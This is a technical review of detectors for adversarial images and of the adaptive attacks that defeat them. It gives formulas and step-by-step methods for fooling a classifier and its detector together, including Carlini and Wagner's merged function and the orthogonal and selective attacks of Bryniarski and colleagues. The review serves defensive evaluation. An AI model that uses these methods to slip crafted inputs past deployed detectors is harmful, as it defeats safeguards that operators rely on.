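Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, tested whether each attack leaves its own traces. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD, DeepFool, two versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack and a patch attack, which alters one small square of the image. They varied the attacked network and the settings, then trained a network to identify which attack had produced an image, or whether the image was clean. The network was right 57.5% of the time from the image alone, recognising only 12% of the clean images, and 94.2% of the time when it was also given the perturbation. Someone who receives an adversarial image doesn't have the perturbation, so the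 researchers trained another network to estimate the clean image and subtracted that estimate from the adversarial image. This also gave 94.2% on CIFAR-10, and 85.5% on a harder set of photographs.

An attack's fingerprint is in the perturbation, and the underlying image hides most of it when the attacks and settings vary. Gong and colleagues' detector had to learn only one perturbation pattern at one strength, which is far easier. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) identified the attack's parameters as well as the algorithm, with 85% accuracy, using JPEG compression to bring out the fingerprint.

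Metzen and colleagues proposed an explanation for why adversarial perturbations are regular enough to detect. If Tanay and Griffin are right that class boundaries are tilted, an adversarial example has moved off the data toward a nearby boundary. A detector can learn the directions of these moves from examples, but only if the attack selects consistently among the many possible perturbations for each image. The attacks they tested evidently did. If this explanation is right, whether a detector works on a new attack depends on whether that attack selects perturbations in the same way as the old one.

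### A stronger attack

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detectors in 2017 and first confirmed the high detection rates. Gong's and Grosse's detectors caught FGSM and JSMA examples almost perfectly, and Metzen and colleagues' detector caught them 99% of the time. Carlini and Wagner then switched to their own attack, still aimed only at the classifier. They trained Gong's and Grosse's detectors on examples from this attack, so it was not new to those detectors.

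| Design | Data | Adversarial images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 98.5% | not given |
| Gong and colleagues | MNIST | 98% | not given |
| Gong and Grosse designs | CIFAR-10 | 70% | 40% |
| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 28% |
| Li and Li, first SVM | MNIST | 62% | 37% |
| Li and Li, first SVM | CIFAR-10 | 56% | 40% |

Carlini and Wagner remarked that neither Gong nor Grosse had claimed robustness on CIFAR-10. This is true of Grosse and colleagues, but Gong and colleagues had reported 99% or more on it, so the drop contradicts their earlier result. The result for Metzen's design may be slightly low because Carlini and Wagner had trouble training it.

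The size of the changes explains much of the difference between the datasets. Against ordinary classifiers, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a mean L2 distortion of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values on a scale of length 1. An FGSM change of 0.03 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 size of about 1.7, ten times as much. Changing every value by the smallest step possible in an 8-bit image gives 0.22, which is still more than the Carlini-Wagner mean. The Carlini-Wagner attack therefore leaves very little for a detector to find on CIFAR-10, while on MNIST it still has to make changes that stand out against a black background.

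The statistical test of Grosse and colleagues, which compares batches of images, also failed against this attack. Carlini and Wagner ran it on 100 adversarial MNIST images and then on adversarial versions of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and it could not distinguish either set from clean images. The adversarial and clean distributions may well differ in ways this test does not detect, even with a large sample.

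An attack can be strong and still be easy to detect. AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, is very good at fooling classifiers within a fixed budget. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) used only the amount of fine and coarse detail in an image, and detected 100% of AutoAttack examples on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. An attack with a fixed budget gains nothing by making a smaller change than the budget allows, while the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works.

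### Newer detectors

Recent detectors transfer better between attacks. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced each image to 51 numbers that describe its frequencies, gradients, edges and texture, and gave them to small classifiers with at most 30,000 parameters. These scored between 97.8% and 99.75% on the attacks used in training and between 86.2% and 99.6% on other attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector for models that take both images and text. It was trained only on PGD examples but also did well on the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack.

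*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares a new method with four others, all trained on FGSM and PGD examples. The new method flagged every Carlini-Wagner example in the test, although it was not trained on any. Two of the others flagged only 51% and 45%. The narrowness of the 2017 detectors is therefore avoidable, but still common.

Ben Hmida and Khan (2026), in *NeuroTrace*, recorded which parts of a network were active for an input and how they were connected, and trained a detector on the resulting graphs. Its accuracy stayed above 96% when the training attacks used the classifier's gradients and the test attacks did not, or the reverse. On CIFAR-10 they allowed perturbations of up to 0.3 on the unit scale, about ten times the usual limit and far larger than the ones that defeated the earlier detectors. They did not test attacks aimed at the detector. Recording a graph took 16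 to 21 seconds per image, and they recommend the method for offline audits and investigating incidents.

### False alarms

Suppose again that 100 of 100,000 inputs are adversarial. At the rates Carlini and Wagner measured, Metzen's design flags 81 of the 100 attacks and 27,972 (28%) of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only 81 of the 28,053 alarms are real, or about 0.3%. The table gives the same calculation for some of the other results.

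| Detector and attack | Attacks flagged | False positive rate | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong, FGSM at the training ε | 99.97% | 0.04% | 40 | 71% |
| Ben Hmida and Khan, PGD | 90.5% | 1% | 999 | 8% |
| *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 5% | 4,995 | 2% |
| Metzen, Carlini-Wagner | 81% | 28% | 27,972 | 0.3% |
| Gong and Grosse, CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 70% | 40% | 39,960 | 0.2% |

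(The 5% for *Provable Adversarial Detection* is calculated from its reported accuracy and precision.) The detector of Gong and colleagues would have been useful in practice against the attack it was trained on, because most of its alarms would have been real. No other detector in the table comes close. A detector that catches 81% of attacks needs a false positive rate of about 0.08% or lower for at least half its alarms to be real. Carlini and Wagner recommended that researchers report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. That is a sensible minimum for reporting, but a 1% false positive rate is far too high when attacks are this rare.

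### A detector that nobody tries to evade

Particle physicists train classifiers on simulated collisions and apply them to real ones, so their concern is errors in the simulation rather than attackers. They check the simulation against real data by comparing the distribution of each measured quantity and the correlations between pairs of quantities. *Shapes are not enough* examines how badly a classifier could go wrong if the simulation had errors that those checks miss. Its attack changes simulated events, each a record of one collision, so that the classifier changes its answer while the distributions and correlations stay nearly the same. On the task of telling Higgs boson events from background, with 30 measured quantities per event, the attack changed the classifier's answer for 89% of events on average.

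The defences were tested on events made by attacking other networks with the same architecture, because an error in the simulation can't depend on the weights of one particular classifier. These attacks changed the classifier's answer for about 70% of events. A detector network that reads the same 30 quantities removed most of them and left 5% to 8%, while adversarial training left 15% to 20%. The detector did about as well against a stricter attack that also preserved non-linear relations between the quantities, but it did noticeably worse when trained on only 2,500 adversarial events.

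Over ten training runs on a second task, separating two kinds of particle jet, the detector flagged the same clean events as adversarial in two, three or four runs more often than independent errors would explain. Some simulated events therefore look adversarial to the detector whatever its starting weights. On real collisions recorded in 2012 at the Large Hadron Collider, the detector accepted about the same share of events as on simulated ones, although the results varied more from run to run.

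The physicists propose using the share of changed answers that remains after detection as an upper limit on the classifier's hidden error. If that share lies within the uncertainties they already know about, they would add no further uncertainty for adversarial effects. The transfer results are a reason for caution, because the detector was trained and tested on events made by the same attack. Simulation errors come from wrong physical assumptions or badly modelled instruments and may not leave the same traces. The remaining share of 5% to 8% is therefore a limit only for this attack, and the share before detection, about 70%, is the safer guide to what an unknown error could do.

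## What happened when the attack took the detector into account?

Gong et al., Grosse et al. and Metzen et al. all tried to evade their own detectors. Their attacks ranged from a single step against the detector alone to repeated steps against the classifier and the detector together, and the detectors did worse against the stronger attacks.

### The designers' own attacks

Gong and colleagues called their test a second-round attack. In the first round, they ran FGSM on the classifier. In the second, they attacked the detector by computing the gradient of its loss on the adversarial images and moving every pixel again in the direction that increased this loss. They planned to check whether images that got past the detector still fooled the classifier, but the detector flagged all the twice-modified images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They concluded that adversarial images are difficult to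 disguise.

This test did not search for an image that fools both networks. The first step targeted only the classifier and the second only the detector, so the second might have undone the first even if it fooled the detector. The second step also had a fixed size, and the detector had learned to flag the speckle that such steps leave. If both steps are the same size, the second either returns each pixel to its original value or moves it 2ε away from that value, which again leaves speckle. An image that the detector accepts might lie a tenth of a step away, but FGSM would miss it because it takes only full steps.

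Gong and colleagues also took one FGSM step against the detector from each clean test image, and the detector then flagged 99% to 100% of them. So the step could get almost any clean image flagged but could not get a flagged image accepted, as one would expect if the detector reacts to the speckle itself. Gong and colleagues did not mind the false alarms because they aimed to block adversarial images. But an attacker could disrupt the system by using the same step to get almost any image rejected.

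Grosse and colleagues computed their attacks on the network with the extra class, so the gradients took the defence into account. They still used FGSM and JSMA. FGSM raises the loss for the current label, and this loss rises when probability moves to any other output, including the extra class. FGSM can therefore push an input towards rejection, which is a failure for the attacker. Their version of JSMA avoided this problem by aiming at the most likely ordinary class other than the current one. On MNIST, it fooled the network about 16% of the time, far more often than FGSM did.

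On DREBIN, the Android malware data, JSMA fooled the original network 99.99% of the time by changing an average of 2.3 of the 955 features. Retraining with the extra class did not make the network more robust, but the attack then had to change up to 5.8 features. From this, Grosse and colleagues claim that when their defence fails to detect an attack, it still makes the attacker change 150% more features.

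Grosse and colleagues also tested attackers who cannot see the defended network and have to train a substitute. To make the attack stronger, they trained the substitute on the same data as the defended network. On MNIST, JSMA examples made on an ordinary substitute fooled the defended network 2.7% of the time, and those made on a substitute with its own extra class fooled it 6.7% of the time. On DREBIN the rates were 0.8% and 35.8%. An attacker who copies the defence as well as the classifier therefore does better, even with a weak attack. Grosse and colleagues put the worst-case detection rate for such attackers at 60%, but in the DREBIN test where the substitute had an extra class, the defended network's extra class rejected only 47.1% of the examples.

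Metzen and colleagues used the strongest attack of the three groups. They extended the basic iterative method so that each step follows both networks:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_x^{\varepsilon}\Bigl\{x_n + \alpha\bigl[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{cls}(x_n, y)) + \sigma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{det}(x_n, 1))\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

$J_{cls}$ is the classifier's loss for the correct label $y$. $J_{det}(x, 1)$ is the detector's loss for the label "adversarial", so raising it lowers the detector's estimated probability that the image is adversarial. The weight σ ranges from 0, which gives the ordinary attack on the classifier, to 1, which ignores the classifier. Metzen and colleagues called this attack a dynamic adversary and found that it worked only with a small step, α = 0.25 on the 0–255 scale instead of the usual 1.

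The formula uses only the signs of the gradients, so a pixel moves by 0.25 when the two networks' gradients have the same sign. When the signs differ, it moves by 0.25 × (1 − 2σ), which is 0.1 when σ is 0.3 and 0.05 when σ is 0.4. For any σ below 0.5, the pixel still moves in the direction that hurts the classifier, but more slowly. With a budget of 1, a pixel reaches the limit in 4 steps if the signs match. If they differ, it needs 10 steps when σ is 0.3 and 20 when σ is 0.4, provided the signs do not change along the way.

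The attack evaded the detector. Metzen and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 1, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. When σ was 0.3 or 0.4, the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%, and the detector's accuracy, counting only the altered images that fooled the classifier, fell close to 0.5, which is chance. A detector can also score 0.5 on a balanced set without guessing at random, for example by accepting 95% of both clean and adversarial images. Metzen and colleagues then trained the detector against this attack and got better results.

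### Merging the classifier and the detector

In May 2017, Carlini and Wagner published stronger attacks on all three designs. The ordinary attack minimises the distance to the original image plus the classifier's loss. In a talk on this work, they explained that the new attack adds the detector's loss to that sum. They advised testers to compute gradients through the full defence.

An extra-class network needs no new term, because the classifier and the detector are already one function. Carlini and Wagner ran their usual attack on it with an ordinary class as the target. For a separate detector, Carlini and Wagner used the merged function described earlier, which they called $G$. Its first $N$ outputs are the classifier's logits, and its last output is

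$$m(x)\,\bigl(1 + d(x)\bigr)$$

where $m(x)$ is the highest class logit and $d(x)$ the detector's logit. If the detector's logit is positive, the last output is the highest, and $G$ rejects the image. If it is negative, the last output falls below the top class logit, and $G$ gives the classifier's own answer. An image that $G$ puts in a chosen ordinary class has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector. The attacker can put $G$ straight into the Carlini-Wagner attack, which lowers the margin between the highest other output and the target's output until it falls below zero.

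The invented cat picture shows how the margin covers both aims. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label it a dog:

| Stage | Cat | Dog | Bird | Detector's logit | Fourth output of $G$ | Margin for dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 6 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Part of the way | 4 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 × 4.5 = 7.2 | 7.2 − 4.5 = 2.7 |
| Classifier fooled, picture flagged | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 × 5 = 7 | 7 − 5 = 2 |
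| Both fooled | 2 | 4.8 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 × 4.8 = 4.32 | 4.32 − 4.8 = −0.48 |

At first the detector accepts the picture, so its output is not the highest competitor and the attack works on the classifier alone. Once dog is the top class and the detector flags the picture, the margin is the top class logit times the detector's logit (5 × 0.4 = 2 in the third row), so it can fall below zero only if the detector's logit does. The attacker does not have to choose a weight between the two networks like the σ that Metzen and colleagues used.

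Carlini and Wagner kept $G$ nearly linear in the logits because no single value of the constant $c$ works if the loss changes by several orders of magnitude during the search. Their attack uses logits for the same reason. A combination built on the detector's probability would have this problem. The slope of the probability with respect to the logit falls by a factor of about 5,500, from 0.25 at a logit of 0 to about 0.000045 at a logit of 10, so a confident detector would give the attack almost no gradient to follow. In $G$, the slope with respect to the detector's logit is the top class logit, which was between 4.5 and 6 throughout the example.

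Carlini and Wagner state the two properties of $G$ without conditions, but the properties hold only if the top class logit is positive. With class logits of −3, −1 and −4 and a detector logit of 0.4, the last output of $G$ is 1.4 × −1 = −1.4, which is lower than −1, so $G$ accepts a picture that the detector flags. An attacker can fix this by adding 10 to every class logit, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The logits become 7, 9 and 6, the last output becomes 12.6, and $G$ rejects the picture.

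### What the attack achieved

Against the MNIST defences of Grosse and Gong, the attack succeeded on every image. It also produced CIFAR-10 images that fooled the classifier and evaded Metzen and colleagues' detector, a result that Carlini and Wagner describe as a complete defeat. Here is the mean L2 distortion it needed with and without the defence:

| Design | Data | No defence | With the defence | Increase |
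|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Gong and colleagues, detector on pixels | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Metzen and colleagues, detector on activations | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner report an increase of 24% for Gong's design and 8% for Grosse's. They were not surprised that the two designs did about equally well on MNIST, because they consider them very similar.

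If an attacker spread an L2 distance of 0.169 evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value would change by about 0.8 on the 0–255 scale. A distance of 0.227 would change each value by about 1.0. On MNIST, where an image has 784 values, the same calculation gives about 19 without the defence and 21 with either defence. These figures are averages, because the attack does not spread its changes evenly.

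### Attacking without the detector's weights

Carlini and Wagner tested whether keeping the detector's parameters secret would stop an attack. They split the MNIST training data in half and trained one extra-class network on each half. The attacker had full access to the first network and none to the second. They generated high-confidence adversarial examples, which lie well inside the target class, on the first network and tried them on the second. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with a mean distortion of 5.3.

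The distortion is much larger than 2.26, but most of the increase comes from transferring the attack from one network to another, which always takes more distortion than attacking a network directly. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same test on two ordinary networks, it also succeeded 98% of the time, with a distortion of 5.1. The extra class increased the distortion needed for the transfer by only 4%. Carlini and Wagner report identical results for Gong's design.

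A distortion of 5.3 is visible on an MNIST digit, since it averages about 48 of 255 per pixel, and Carlini and Wagner say that 3.68 is near the level that people notice. So an attacker without the weights cannot use this attack to fool these MNIST networks invisibly. The same is true of the undefended network, so little of this protection comes from the extra class.

In the substitute test by Grosse and colleagues, the attacker trained on exactly the same data as the defended network, and at most 6.7% of the MNIST examples got through. Carlini and Wagner's attacker had less information because it trained on different images, but it succeeded 98% of the time by using a stronger attack and allowing larger changes to the inputs.

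Keeping Metzen's detector secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner assumed an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector, and trained two detectors on separate halves of the data. Low-confidence examples made against one detector evaded the other 84% of the time. High-confidence examples did so 98% of the time. Their mean distortion was 28% larger, at about 0.29, which is an average change of 1.3 on the 0–255 scale and still too small to see.

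### Why one small change can satisfy both aims

A detector adds a second condition for the attacker to meet, but images that meet both conditions can still be close to the original. Metzen and colleagues correctly argued that the regions that fool both networks are a small subset of the regions that fool the classifier, but the size of a region doesn't determine its distance from the original image.

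A linear model shows how. Suppose that both networks have flat boundaries near the image. The classifier changes its label once the image has moved 0.17 in a direction $u$, and the detector accepts the result once the image has moved 0.15 in a direction $v$. Any other movement that is perpendicular to both directions has no effect on either network. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular to each other, the attacker can make both moves without one affecting the other, and the shortest combined move follows from Pythagoras:

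$$\sqrt{0.17^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.227$$

The two pushes add up to 0.32, but the attacker pays only 0.227, which is 34% more than for the classifier alone. In general, if the two pushes are $a$ and $b$ and the cosine of the angle between the directions is $\rho$, the shortest change that achieves both has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2 + b^2 - 2\rho ab}{1-\rho^2}}$$

Moving towards one aim also helps with the other if the cosine is positive, and hinders it if the cosine is negative. If the cosine is above $b/a$, here 0.88, the perturbation that fools the classifier is also enough to evade the detector.

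| Cosine between the directions | Length of the shortest joint change | Increase over 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.17 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 9% |
| 0 | 0.23 | 33% |
| −0.5 | 0.32 | 88% |
| −0.9 | 0.72 | 321% |

The joint change becomes several times larger only when the two directions conflict severely, and it is impossible only when they are exactly opposite. A CIFAR-10 image gives the attacker 3,072 dimensions to work in, and two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02.

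These numbers illustrate the geometry and do not measure the real networks. The pushes of 0.17 and 0.15 were chosen so that the perpendicular case would match the distortion that Carlini and Wagner found for Metzen's detector. A detector push of only 0.045 with a cosine of −0.5 also gives 0.227, so the measured distortion cannot distinguish a detector that requires a larger push perpendicular to the attack from one that requires a small push partly against it. The model also simplifies the detector. A real detector accepts the clean image and begins to flag it as the attack changes it, so a flat boundary can describe only the area around the final altered image.

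The directions are probably not random either, because the builder trains the detector on changes that fool this classifier. Moving towards a wrong label should therefore tend to make the detector more likely to flag the input. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) report that the classifier's and detector's gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, and they designed an attack for this case.

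### Attacks that avoid wasting the budget

Attackers usually target two networks within a fixed perturbation budget by adding their losses, with a weight λ on the detector's. Bryniarski and colleagues argue that this search often uses up its budget fooling one network by a wide margin while the other is still correct, which they call perturbation waste. A suitable λ exists for each image on which the attack can succeed, but the attacker does not know it in advance, and it may have to change during the search. This is perhaps why Metzen's attack brought the detector close to chance only at certain values of σ.

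Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, follows the classifier's gradient at each step where the classifier does not yet give the target label, and the detector's gradient at each step where it does. The search therefore never changes the image to satisfy a condition it already meets. Carlini and Wagner's function has a similar effect, because the detector does not affect the margin when it accepts the image.

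When the gradients conflict, though, each step for one network can undo the last step for the other. The second remedy, orthogonal gradient descent, removes from each step the part that affects the other network. If $g_f$ is the classifier's gradient and $g_d$ the detector's, a step on the classifier follows

$$g_f - \frac{g_f \cdot g_d}{\|g_d\|^2}\, g_d$$

which is perpendicular to the detector's gradient. Take the conflicting case from the linear model, with gradients of length 1 and a cosine of −0.5. A plain step of length 1 on the classifier gains 1 there and loses 0.5 on the detector. The corrected step gains 0.75 on the classifier and loses nothing on the detector. Its length is 0.87, so it also uses less of the budget.

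Bryniarski and colleagues tried the attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The attacker always had full access and had to reach a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than reaching any wrong label. An attack counted as successful if the classifier gave the target label and the detector accepted the image at a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images. In the original tests, attacks had succeeded at most 13% of the time. The table gives the higher of the two attacks' success rates for two L-infinity budgets on the unit scale.

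| Detector | Success in the original test | Success at 0.01 | Success at 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot, which plants patterns in the classifier that attacks tend to find | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis, a network that reads the classifier's activations | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, which compares two classifiers | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis, which looks at differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

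Dense Layer Analysis, a direct descendant of Metzen's design, did best at the smaller budget, where the orthogonal attack succeeded only 37% of the time and the selective attack 83%. The orthogonal attack, though more sophisticated, is therefore not always the better one. At the larger budget, the attacks on the detectors succeeded between 62% and 98% of the time, even with a threshold that rejected half of all clean images.

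The result for steganalysis is a little weaker than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues did not break the exact system its designers proposed. The original detector used an ensemble of simple classifiers that has no usable gradient, so they trained a small neural network on the same pixel statistics and attacked that. They also replaced a counting step in those statistics with an approximation that has a gradient. Their result still shows that the statistics do not reliably reveal an attack. For the Honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis detectors, they sent their images to the designers, who confirmed that the attacks worked.

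### Is a more expensive attack a partial success?

Defenders can count these results as a gain, because the attacker had to make larger changes. Grosse and colleagues wrote that their extra class makes attacks harder in all cases. In a later version of their paper, they acknowledged that it is vulnerable to optimisation-based attacks but pointed out that these take more computation. That is not much of an obstacle, however, since Bryniarski and colleagues needed only a few minutes on one graphics processor for their attacks on CIFAR-10 and a few hours for ImageNet.

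Carlini and Wagner measured the 34% increase in distortion but gave it little weight, because the altered CIFAR-10 images still look the same as the originals. For photographs, they have the better argument. The increase would matter if it made an invisible change visible, but it raises the average change only from about 0.8 to about 1.0 on a scale of 255. The resulting L2 distance of 0.227 is about an eighth of the distance produced by changing every value by 8, the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

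Another defence in the same study raised the required distortion by more. It runs the classifier many times while randomly switching off some of its units, and rejects the image if the answers vary. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner needed a mean distortion of 3.68 on MNIST, up from 2.05, and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, which they put at about five times the distortion needed without the defence. They called it the only defence they tested that was not completely broken, although the altered CIFAR-10 images still looked unchanged. They also judged the designs that use a second neural network to be the least effective. This is a bit harsh, since they reported in their summary that those designs raised distortion by 8% to 34%, while three methods based on principal component analysis did not raise it.

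The defenders' argument is stronger for malware than for images. An attacker can change pixels freely, but changing a feature of an Android app changes the program, which must still do what the attacker wants. Having to change 5.8 features instead of 2.3 could therefore be a real obstacle. However, Grosse and colleagues let their attack change any feature and did not check whether the apps would still work, so their figures do not show how much harder the attacker's job became.

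### How to test a detector

Carlini and Wagner ended their paper with advice for anyone proposing a detector, and said that most of the papers they examined followed none of it.

1. Use a strong iterative attack. FGSM and JSMA are reasonable first tests, but most of the detectors that caught them failed against stronger attacks.
2. Show that an attacker who knows the detector's parameters fails. The tester should write a differentiable function that is lowest when the image fools the classifier and passes the detector, and run a strong attack on it.
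3. Report true and false positive rates instead of accuracy, with at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve.
4. Test on more than MNIST. Several defences that raised the distortion on MNIST did much less, or nothing, on CIFAR-10.
5. Publish the code. Seven of the ten defences had no public code, even after Carlini and Wagner contacted the designers, and they had to rebuild them.

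Carlini and Wagner use an accuracy of 60% to illustrate the third point. On a balanced test set, a detector that flags 20% of adversarial images and no clean ones scores 60%, and so does a detector that flags 90% of adversarial images and 70% of clean ones. An operator could use the first as a partial safeguard, but the second would reject most legitimate traffic. Comparing their detection rates at a fixed false positive rate of 1% distinguishes the two.

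The 1% figure is a much stricter standard for the detector than the one Carlini and Wagner used in their own attacks. They assumed a defender who tolerates a false positive rate as high as 50%, and tried to make the detector do no better than chance even then. A real attacker might be content to succeed far less than half the time, so an attack that fails by their standard could still be a serious threat.

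The second recommendation is the hardest to follow, because an attack may fail only because the tester built it badly. Gong and colleagues attacked their own detector and concluded that it was robust. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against running their attack blindly for the same reason. Their attack removes one known cause of failure, but a new detector may need an attack designed specifically for it.

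## Can a detector be trained against attacks aimed at it?

In 2017 Metzen and colleagues attacked their detector, then trained it on that attack. An ordinary detector's training set contains no images altered to get past it, so they made such images during training and labelled them adversarial. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained classifiers in a similar way. Later researchers repeated the idea with larger networks and stronger attacks, and some looked for methods that didn't need it.

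### Dynamic adversary training

Metzen and colleagues called their method dynamic adversary training. The classifier stays frozen, and only the detector's training examples change:

1. Take a mini-batch, a small group of clean images that the training processes together.
2. Select each image for alteration with a probability of one half.
3. Draw σ, the weight that divides the attack between the two networks, at random from 0 to 1.
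4. Run the dynamic attack on the selected images, using the gradients of the classifier and of the detector with its current weights.
5. Label the altered images 1 and the others 0, update the detector, and move on to the next mini-batch.

An ordinary detector trains on one adversarial copy of each image. Here the attack makes a new copy each time an image comes up, and the copies differ because the detector's weights have changed and σ is random. When σ is near 1, the classifier still labels many altered images correctly, but the detector learns to flag them anyway.

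Because the detector and the attack keep adapting to each other, the detector could learn to catch one kind of image and forget how to catch an earlier kind. Metzen and colleagues warned of this but found that training converged stably without careful tuning.

They tested the hardened detector with the same attack, with ε set to 1 on the 0–255 scale and σ varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The ordinary detector had been close to chance when σ was 0.3 or 0.4, while the hardened one was more than 70% accurate at every σ.

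Carlini and Wagner's objection to accuracy scores applies to this figure. The table shows some detectors that would score 70% on a balanced test set and the alarms each would raise if 100 of 100,000 inputs were adversarial.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 40 | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 50 | 9,990 |
| 70% | 30% | 70 | 29,970 |
| 100% | 60% | 100 | 59,940 |

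Only the detector in the top row would be useful, because the other three would bury the real attacks in false alarms.

The test set may not have been balanced, either. Metzen and colleagues counted only the altered images that fooled the classifier, and they do not mention using an equal number of clean ones. Few altered images fool the classifier when σ is high. If 2,000 did, a detector that labeled every image clean would score 83% on those 2,000 and the 10,000 clean test images. The 70% figure is more informative at low σ, where at least 7,000 of the 10,000 altered images fooled the classifier and the same detector would score at most 59%.

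The limit on changes was also tiny, an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's attack had beaten the ordinary detector with an average change of about 1 per value, but it spreads its changes unevenly, so many of its images would have exceeded this limit.

Metzen and colleagues suggested that hardening leaves fewer images that fool both networks, and that the remaining ones may be in irregular places where gradient-based attacks have trouble finding them. Having fewer such images would be a real gain, but making them harder to find helps only until someone develops a better search. The selective attack of Bryniarski and colleagues would be a good test because it in effect switches σ between 0 and 1 during the search. Metzen's attack keeps σ constant, so the hardened detector was not trained on images made this way.

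### Outside tests of Metzen's detector

Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, the best-known re-test, reports completely defeating a detector trained on fixed attacks. It reports no test of the version hardened against attacks aimed at the detector, so the result applies only to the ordinary version.

Lu and colleagues also attacked Metzen's detector, in order to compare it with their own SafetyNet. They adapted several standard attacks to target the classifier and the detector together. On CIFAR-10, the altered images fell into three groups:

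| Attack on both networks | Label still correct | Wrong label, flagged | Wrong label, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 38.6% | 40.7% | 20.7% |
| L2 | 60.6% | 27.1% | 12.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 74.6% | 23.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepFool | 3.8% | 0% | 96.2% |

The success rates in the first three rows are low partly because the attacks were weak. The L2 and fast gradient sign versions left most images correctly labelled. DeepFool fooled the classifier on almost every image, and the detector flagged none of them. On ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, the share of images that fooled both networks ranged from 21% for the fast gradient sign attack to 100% for DeepFool.

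Lu and colleagues stood to benefit from showing that the rival design was weak, but Metzen and colleagues had already found the same weakness. Lu and colleagues do not mention dynamic adversary training, and they blame the detector's well-behaved gradients, so they probably tested the ordinary version. The 70% result for the hardened detector therefore depends on its designers' own test.

### Retraining on images that fool both networks

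Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, proposed a similar method called RADAR. They described how to make detectors robust as an open question, although Metzen's method had been published seven years earlier.

RADAR's detector is a full-sized image network with two outputs. Like Gong and colleagues' detector, it takes pixels as input. RADAR tried three VGG and three ResNet architectures. It trained each detector for 20 epochs on PGD attacks against the classifier alone, then for up to 20 more on images from the orthogonal attack of Bryniarski and colleagues, recomputed for every batch against both the classifier and the current detector. Each batch had equal numbers of clean and altered images. The L-infinity budget was 16 on the 0–255 scale, twice the usual one.

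The table gives averages over the six detectors. Attack success is the share of attacks that fool both networks when the detector's threshold rejects 5% of clean images.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after | SVHN before | SVHN after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, PGD on the classifier | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Area under the curve, orthogonal attack | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
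| Area under the curve, selective attack | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Attack success, orthogonal attack | 84% | 1% | 98% | 0% |
| Attack success, selective attack | 85% | 2% | 98% | 0% |

An area of 0 is worse than guessing. It means the detector rated practically every altered image as less suspicious than the clean ones. After retraining, the VGG-11 detector on CIFAR-10 did worst, with the two attacks succeeding 4% and 6% of the time.

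These are by far the best results for any detector trained this way, but there are signs that the attacks were too weak. The journal version of *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) adds tests on 50 ImageNet classes and with smaller budgets. The attacks generally succeeded less often as the budget grew. A good attack would do at least as well with a larger budget, because an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 16 can still submit an image that differs from the original by only 1. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success rates ranged from 0% to 17% across detectors and budgets. If a detector misses 17% of attacks at a small budget, its true miss rate at 16 is at least 17%, even if the measured rate there is close to zero.

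A coarse search may be one reason. The attack took steps of 0.03 on the unit scale, nearly half the budget of 0.063, and steps that long can jump over a narrow region where both networks fail. Metzen and colleagues had found that their own attack worked only with small steps. Lapid and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss for 20 images per detector. The loss dropped to zero within a few steps before retraining, but afterwards it levelled off at values often orders of magnitude higher. They take this as evidence of robustness, but a stuck search produces the same curve.

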